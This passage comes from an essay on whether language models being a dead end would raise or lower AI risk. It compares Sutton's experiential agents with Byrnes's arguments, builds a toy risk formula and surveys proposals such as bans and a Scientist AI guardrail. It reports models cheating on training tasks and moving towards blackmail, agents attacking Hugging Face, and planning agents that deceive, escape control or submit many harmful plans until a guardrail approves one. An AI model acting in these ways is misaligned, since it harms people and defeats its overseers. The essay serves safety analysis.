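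Similar methods could help explain a real incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved and search their training data for similar behaviour. A fuller investigation would involve removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Wijk and colleagues didn't have this access. They couldn't run the internal model most involved in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

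### From short episodes to a lifelong stream

A language model in RLVR usually works on one task, gets a reward and starts again. A trick that takes months to work would get no reward, so the model can't learn it that way. The Hugging Face attack is closer to the experiential setting, since it lasted several days and the agents spent much of that time preparing. But they were preparing to pass a single test, so their behaviour doesn't show whether an agent with a horizon of years would seek long-term influence.

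The agents in that incident also spread new tricks by messaging each other, whereas an experiential agent's own learning would reinforce any trick that earned reward. This can happen quickly, as it did when Jose and Stastny's models went from their normal behaviour to almost constant cheating within 24 training steps. Researchers choose how much a model learns at each step, so a careful developer could make an experiential agent learn more slowly.

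Emergent misalignment may carry over less well to an agent that has never read human text. It seems to depend partly on a link between cheating and being bad, which a language model has probably learned from people. Without this link, learning to falsify a sensor reading might not make the agent more likely to blackmail someone. But the agent also wouldn't have learned from people that blackmail is wrong. If blackmail brought reward, it could come to use it without thinking of itself as bad.

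The remedy, inoculation prompting, would also be hard to transfer to an agent that never stops learning. It works because training and use are separate. During training, developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable, and they remove that permission before release. An agent that never stops learning would still be learning while people used it, so permission to cheat while it learns would also be permission to cheat its users. Jose and Stastny's attempt to protect a model before its later training resembles what the developers of such an agent would need, and it made matters worse.

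Impossible tasks are likely to be common outside the laboratory too. OpenAI can remove a broken problem from a benchmark once it notices the mistake, but a health agent rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate will eventually run out of healthy ways to do it. A fit person's heart rate can fall only so far, and some illnesses keep it high whatever the person does. The agent will then be in much the same position as a model whose program can't pass a faulty test. Unless its developers have also rewarded it for reporting that nothing more can be done, its only way to increase its reward may be to give the user drugs or interfere with the sensor.

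## If language models are a dead end, is AI less dangerous or more?

To call language models a dead end is to claim that they will not reach general intelligence, the ability to learn and do almost any mental work that people can. This can sound reassuring, because most of the AI that worries people today is built on language models. But concluding that we are safe for now also requires believing that no other kind of AI will reach general intelligence soon, and concluding that we are safe for good requires believing that any AI that ever reaches it will be harmless.

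People who agree that language models are a dead end disagree about how soon another approach will succeed and whether that would be good. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton says the kind of mind he wants to build is "within reach", and he looks forward to it. Byrnes also expects something other than language models to reach superintelligence, but he thinks it will probably kill everyone. Someone else might think that language models will stall and that the next good idea is fifty years away. These three people should feel very differently about the coming decades.

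A system can also be dangerous without being generally intelligent. Sutton puts the skilled use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face were language models. Some dangers don't depend on whether language models are a dead end. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, or a government that wants to watch its citizens more closely, can try to use existing models even if language models never get much better. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes observes that many people who are moderately concerned about AI worry at least as much about bioterrorism and dictatorship as about ruthless machines, and he agrees that these problems need attention.

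### A rough calculation

A simple formula shows how the different beliefs combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

risk = p × a + (1 − p) × q × b

Here p is the chance that language models reach dangerous ability within some period, and a is the risk of catastrophe if they do. If they don't, q is the chance that experiential agents arrive within the same period, and b is the risk of catastrophe from those agents.

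Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, so experiential agents are four times as dangerous. After listening to Sutton, someone lowers their estimate of the chance that language models will reach dangerous ability from 80% to 20%.

| Chance that experiential agents arrive (q) | Risk when p = 0.8 | Risk when p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a long period) | 12% | 18% |
| 0.1 (a short period) | 8.8% | 5.2% |

Losing faith in language models should make this person more worried about the long period and less worried about the short one. Lowering p shifts probability from a world with risk a to a world with risk q × b, so the total risk rises only if q × b exceeds a. With these numbers, that happens when q is above 25%.

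The answer therefore depends heavily on how far ahead we look. If experiential agents had a 5% chance of arriving each year, q would reach 10% after about two years, 25% after five to six, and 50% after thirteen to fourteen. Someone could, without contradiction, feel safer about the next three years and less safe about the next twenty.

Sutton's comments suggest that q isn't tiny. He hopes for a "massively superior" form of continual deep learning in the next couple of years. But he says that nobody in the field has built a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. MuZero arguably did this in games, and Sutton's cofounder Khurram Javed makes the narrower claim that nobody has built a system that plans with concepts it discovered for itself. Sutton and Javed are hiring staff, so they have good reason to give optimistic dates, but they still describe important parts of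 the work as undone.

### What the formula leaves out

Language models could lead to experiential agents, although the formula treats the two as alternatives. Google DeepMind (2026) lists a change of paradigm as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up. On that route, the success of the old kind of system leads to the new kind. A commenter on *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* expects steeply declining returns if language models automate only the trial-and-error research that AI companies do now, but dramatically faster progress if they can recognise a better paradigm and switch to it.

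This possibility can reverse the result. Suppose that if language models reach dangerous ability without causing a catastrophe, there is an 80% chance that they help someone build experiential agents within the period. The risk in the world where language models succeed then rises from 10% to about 39%. With q at 0.5, lowering p from 0.8 to 0.2 now cuts the total risk from 35% to 24%, whereas before it raised the total from 12% to 18%. Trustworthy language models might also help make the new agents safe. If they cut the risk from those agents from 0.4 to 0.1, the two totals are almost the same, at 18% and 19%.

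It may also be hard to tell which kind of system we have. Javed thinks Oak Lab's algorithms could train a new foundation model, the general-purpose network behind today's chatbots, if training starts from scratch. A model trained on human text that then kept learning while in use would be a hybrid, and neither a nor b obviously applies to it.

The formula omits misuse, which would add a similar amount to every figure in the table. It also excludes catastrophes that happen just after the period ends. It treats b as fixed, although b depends on what people do before the agents arrive.

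### Why LeCun and Sutton are not afraid

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known person to dismiss both language models and the fear of AI. His reason for dismissing the fear has little to do with language models. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from a survival instinct, which animals evolved but machines don't need. If they are right, b is small, and an intelligent agent of any design should be fairly safe unless somebody builds the urge into it.

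This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume an instinct. LeCun would have to show that an agent planning over years has no practical reason to guard its power supply, or that its designers can easily remove that reason. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes groups him with Silver and Sutton as people who expect powerful AI to come from RL agents and believe they already know roughly how to make such agents obedient or kind. Byrnes had already written a similar reply to LeCun's design for an autonomous agent.

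At a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, Sutton called the fear of AI "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some people do gain money or influence from this fear, and others gain from playing it down, but neither fact shows how dangerous AI is.

Sutton's more substantial argument is about cooperation. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, in a 2023 debate, called it an unnecessary presumption that AI with its own goals would be catastrophic. People have different goals too, and they mostly live together without anyone aligning them perfectly. Sutton suggested that some AI systems might be more like citizens than tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be wrong. He gave self-driving cars as an exception. In Shanghai he said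 that both people and AI flourish through "decentralized cooperation", which he prefers to having everyone pursue a common purpose.

Human cooperation depends partly on a rough balance of power, though. Suppose an agent gains 10 from trading with people and 30 from taking what they have, but loses 100 if it tries to take it and fails. Trading is better unless the agent's chance of success is above about 85%. An agent with no concern for people would therefore be a reliable partner only until its chance of success passed that level, when it would become dangerous.

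Byrnes makes the same objection with a historical example. Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but many found it more profitable to kill or enslave them and take their land. He contrasts these Europeans with working adults, who could take everything their pets and their frail, retired parents have but don't, because they like having them around. Cooperation between unequal parties lasts when the stronger one cares about the weaker, and Byrnes complains that Sutton has no plan for making AI care.

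At the 2023 debate, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas gave Sutton some support, saying that there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This seems wrong if other species count. People wiped out the dodo without wanting to dominate it, largely as a side effect of hunting it and bringing other animals to its island.

Sutton's own account of the future makes the balance of power hard to rely on. He told Patel that succession, in which AI or technologically enhanced people take over from present-day humanity, is inevitable. He argues that nobody governs the world with a single view of how to run it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

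That last step is close to what Bostrom claims, and Sutton treats it as almost certain. So he and the people he criticises disagree less about who will hold power than about whether to mind. Sutton minds less because he thinks the present world is "pretty bad", because most people have never had much say in how it is run, and because he sees designed minds as a great new stage in the history of the universe. He told Patel that we can choose to see them as our offspring and be proud of them.

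Patel accepted all four steps but was not reassured. He said that future Nazis would also be human and we'd still object to handing them power, so kinship alone isn't enough reason to accept a transfer of power. He proposed treating AI as good parents treat children, by giving it sound values without trying to plan its life. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone agrees on, but he agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and called this very important. But if the most intelligent beings inevitably gain power, people who don't want to give it up may have no way to refuse.

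Sutton told Patel that succession could have bad outcomes as well as good ones. Byrnes suspects Sutton thinks humanity must either build superintelligence as fast as possible and accept the risk of extinction, or prevent it forever with a worldwide dictatorship. Someone who saw only these two options might reasonably choose the first while regarding extinction as a drawback, and Byrnes says it would be inaccurate to call Sutton omnicidal. Byrnes objects that there are many other options, including building superintelligence later with a tested plan for making it treat people well.

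On the Sequoia podcast, an investor asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. Sutton said he didn't think so at all, and that the world would become more exciting for humans. He and Javed also expect many artificial minds rather than one, because no mind could know everything. The world contains too much for a single system to learn, and two equally complex systems can't fully model each other.

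This is a fair objection to stories in which one all-knowing machine outwits everybody. A population of AIs might also keep any single member in check. But European empires restrained each other for centuries while conquering much of the rest of the world, and AIs might restrain each other and still conquer people. Sutton describes these minds as having "a single design", so they could also share the same faults. The attack on Hugging Face didn't require any of the agents involved to know everything.

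### Byrnes's either-or argument

Byrnes accepts much of Sutton's view of language models but draws the opposite conclusion about danger. He asks what would explain an AI's success at founding and running innovative companies for years, or at inventing new branches of science. The AI can't be choosing its actions at random, and he thinks only two explanations are realistic.

An AI can pursue certain outcomes by searching for actions that bring them about, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. RL and planning algorithms do this by design. Or it can copy what skilled people do, as he thinks language models mostly do today.

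Byrnes then argues that language models will either be overtaken by another kind of AI, based on consequentialism, or become consequentialist themselves. They will be overtaken if they keep getting nearly all their ability from imitation, because they will then never get far beyond what people have written. In his view, developers can take them far beyond human text only by making them consequentialist. He expects language models to be overtaken, but he thinks the other outcome would be just as dangerous. He says developers will keep trying until something works, because there is a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can invent whole new industries as people have done.

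Byrnes thinks consequentialism is dangerous because a planner will pursue even a harmless-sounding goal by any means that work, as he argues in his objections to Silver and Sutton's rewards. He says that anyone who worked with RL or planning agents before language models became dominant will confirm that such agents behave this way unless their programmers prevent it. He doesn't object to ruthless programs that play chess or design computer chips.

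The argument depends on the words "by default". The first branch leads to ruthless AI only if developers fail to build in something like human social drives. Nobody yet knows how to build in such drives, but further research could change that.

The second branch is easier to dispute. One commenter suggested that a language model given a lot of RL could become a consequentialist with human-like goals, because it would have started from human behaviour. As discussed under hybrid systems, nobody has settled how long the influence of that starting point would last. The commenter thought developers could probably make such a system work, but would probably make it ruthless by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

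The argument also applies only to systems that go far beyond human knowledge. Byrnes's imaginary opponent points out that even leading experts usually take just one small step beyond what others have done. An AI limited to small steps could still run a company, break into computers or work for a dictator. Even if Byrnes is right about superintelligence, much of the risk in the next few years could come from systems that fall well short of it.

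In the formula, Byrnes's view means that a and b are about equal, because any system that reaches superintelligence will be ruthless whatever it started as. This has a surprising consequence. If both are 0.4 and q is 0.5, lowering p from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the risk from 36% to 24%. If the period is long enough for experiential agents to be certain, the risk is 40% whatever p is. So someone who agrees with Byrnes shouldn't become more frightened on learning that language models are a dead end. They should expect to have more time before the same danger arrives. (Byrnes's own figure would be much higher than 40%, since he thinks even a 50% chance of survival is wildly optimistic.)

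### Who should be most alarmed by a dead end

If language models are a dead end, the people with most reason to worry are those who consider them relatively safe. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay written shortly after OpenAI announced its o3 model, makes the case for the safety of systems trained purely to model language. Such a system learns to produce text like that of human-level writers, so there is only weak pressure on it to surpass them. It isn't trained to plan ahead, so its training does little to encourage strategic lying. Developers can combine many calls to such a model into a more capable system and still read the reasoning that passes between the calls.

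Open-ended RL, which rewards a model for solving hard problems by whatever reasoning works, changes each of these points. It rewards planning, no longer ties the model's ability to the human level, and rewards any text that helps the model reach the answer, including text that hides information. The essay doesn't object to RLHF, because that mostly makes a model more helpful without adding much ability. In the comments, its author agreed that training an AI to accomplish things in the real world would be far more dangerous than training it to solve mathematics problems. By this ranking, Silver and Sutton's agents are among the more dangerous systems.

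One commenter argued nearly the reverse. Given two equally capable systems, they would prefer a weak text generator that RL has taught to reason aloud over a stronger one that does everything in a single unreadable step. They accepted that adding RL to a particular model makes it riskier. The essay's author replied that the comparison shouldn't hold capability fixed, because the first priority is to avoid reaching a dangerous level of capability at all.

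They disagree largely about whether anyone can stop before AI reaches a dangerous level. If developers will reach that level by some route anyway, it makes sense to ask which route is easiest to supervise. Another commenter put the chance that humanity would stop at pure language models at about 0%, because people want systems that do their work rather than tell them how to do it. Developers have since trained models with much more RL and connected them to real computers, which supports this view.

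*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* has a similar limit. It says developers could not plausibly produce a schemer, an AI that feigns good behaviour while pursuing its own aims, just by enlarging networks and applying pretraining and light RLHF. A commenter asked whether the author would be as relaxed about training an AI for an extremely long time on rewards for real outcomes, if that turned out to be the best way to make it powerful. People who think language models are a dead end say something like this will be necessary. If they are right, confidence based on the mildness of the training would need a new justification.

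Language models have also been learning more from experience, through RL. If they reach dangerous ability mainly by imitating people, a may be much smaller than b. If they get there only after enormous amounts of RL, the two may be closer. With b at 0.4 and a at 0.3, a dead end would raise the total risk only if experiential agents had more than a 75% chance of arriving. So the more developers train language models with RL, the less it matters for safety whether Sutton is right that they are a dead end.

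### Banning the agents or building something else

Some of the strongest warnings don't depend on how developers build an agent. Michael Cohen had argued with Hutter and Osborne that an advanced RL agent would seize control of its reward. He later extended the argument with a group that included Yoshua Bengio, another winner of the 2018 Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, coauthor of the standard AI textbook. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents in general, not only RL agents, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. The argument would apply both to a language model that planned far ahead and to a health agent that learned everything from experience.

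They also think that testing a sufficiently capable agent is unlikely to reveal the danger. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous to run, and if the test doesn't, an agent that can tell the difference has no reason to misbehave. Tests of language models have uncovered plenty of misbehaviour, sometimes by accident, but those models may not yet be capable enough for the argument to apply.

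They propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. These rules would stop Silver's company well before it reached its goal. Regulators would also have to set a capability limit for a type of system they couldn't safely test.

Controlling resources works best if dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Sutton and Javed want their 20-watt agent to have a trillion parameters, or weights. Javed admits that this is impossible on current hardware, because just storing that many numbers would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms. If he is right, a regulator who watched for large data centres would miss such an agent. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.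 That rule wouldn't depend on how much electricity an agent used, but somebody would have to observe the agent's actions.

Bengio has also worked on a way to get the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* invokes the precautionary principle to argue against the current race to build general-purpose agents. It proposes instead a Scientist AI, which would try to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own, so it should have no reason to gain power or avoid being switched off.

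People could use a Scientist AI to speed up research, including on AI safety, and as a guardrail for agents that other developers build anyway. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the system would block the action if it seemed too risky. In the formula, widespread use of Scientist AI in place of agents would lower q, and its use as a guardrail would lower b.

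If Silver and Sutton are right about the value of experience, a Scientist AI would be limited in what it could discover, because a system that never acts has to rely on data from others. It could still propose experiments for people to carry out, as a theoretical physicist does, but this would be slower than letting an agent run a laboratory. The added safety might justify the slower pace, but a developer who used an agent instead would have a commercial advantage.

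The guardrail has a different weakness. A capable agent searches through many plans, and the guardrail may wrongly approve a harmful one. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. An agent that submits 100 different harmful plans has about a 10% chance of getting at least one approved, and one that submits 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The operators could prevent this by stopping the agent after the first few refusals. They'd have more trouble if the agent had learned to predict which plans the guardrail would approve. An agent with years of its own experience might also understand the effects of its actions better than the system checking them.

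### More time but perhaps less warning

If language models are a dead end, people will probably have longer to prepare for superintelligence. Governments could use the delay to write laws and train inspectors, and researchers could use it to look for a reward function that makes an agent care about people. But safety researchers would have to work without the help that more capable language models might have given them.

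But the new agents might arrive with less warning. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarises Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe. One of the plan's main assumptions is that development will be locally continuous, so that each system is only moderately more capable than the one before. Developers can then learn from the faults of one model before they build the next. A change of paradigm could break this pattern, because developers might learn little about the first capable experiential agent from the faults of the last language model.

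Javed expects the new approach to get worse results before it gets better ones. He thinks the large AI companies won't try it for this reason, because they can't let their products fall behind. Experiential agents could therefore look unimpressive for years while the public and regulators concentrated on language models that scored much higher. Few outsiders would see Oak Lab's agents improve, because the lab plans to grow slowly to perhaps two or three handfuls of people.

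Once an agent worked, its use could spread quickly. Sutton points out that digital minds are easy to copy, so developers could duplicate an experienced agent instead of training each one from the beginning. He and Javed think that, with the right algorithms, a trillion-parameter mind might already be able to run on about 2,000 watts. If so, a data centre built for language models could run 50,000 copies on 100 megawatts of spare power, or five million if each copy needed only 20 watts.

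Progress within the new paradigm could still be gradual. The first experiential agents would presumably be clumsy, like the one that cut down its trees, and their developers could study how they fail. Those failures would be a useful warning only if stronger agents failed in the same ways and the developers were looking for the right things.

### Safety research that may not transfer

Most safety researchers aren't studying such agents. Byrnes estimated in April 2025 that more than 90% of the people working on the safety of advanced AI focused on language models, and he described his own work on RL agents as a lonely pursuit. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* says that most technical safety work makes no progress on the hard part of the problem, which, according to its title, is making RL robust. If both are right and language models turn out to be a dead end, much of what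 the field has learned would be about the wrong systems.

Several of the best current methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring, inoculation prompting and character training, rely on what a model has learned from human text, so they would be of little use on an agent that had never read any. Tests in simulation and short-horizon training like MONA depend less on language. Experience investigating incidents such as the Hugging Face attack should also be useful, because outside investigators need access and good records whatever kind of agent they study. Greenblatt's more general optimism about transfer applies mainly to hybrids.

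Some older research might become relevant again. Byrnes says specialists already understood almost everything in his reply to Silver and Sutton fifteen years earlier, when safety papers typically studied an agent with a reward function. He cites Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. That work described the problem in general terms but didn't solve it, so researchers could start from it but would still need to find a method.

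The value of the extra time therefore depends on what people do with it. Suppose that 90 of every 100 safety researchers study language models and that 30% of what they learn applies to experiential agents. In ten years of delay, the 100 researchers would do about as much useful work as if they had all studied experiential agents for four years. They could improve on this by moving some people to experiential agents now. Even a researcher who disagrees with Sutton and thinks language models will probably succeed has reason to want more than a tenth of the field working on experiential agents, if those agents could be several times as dangerous and have had so little attention.
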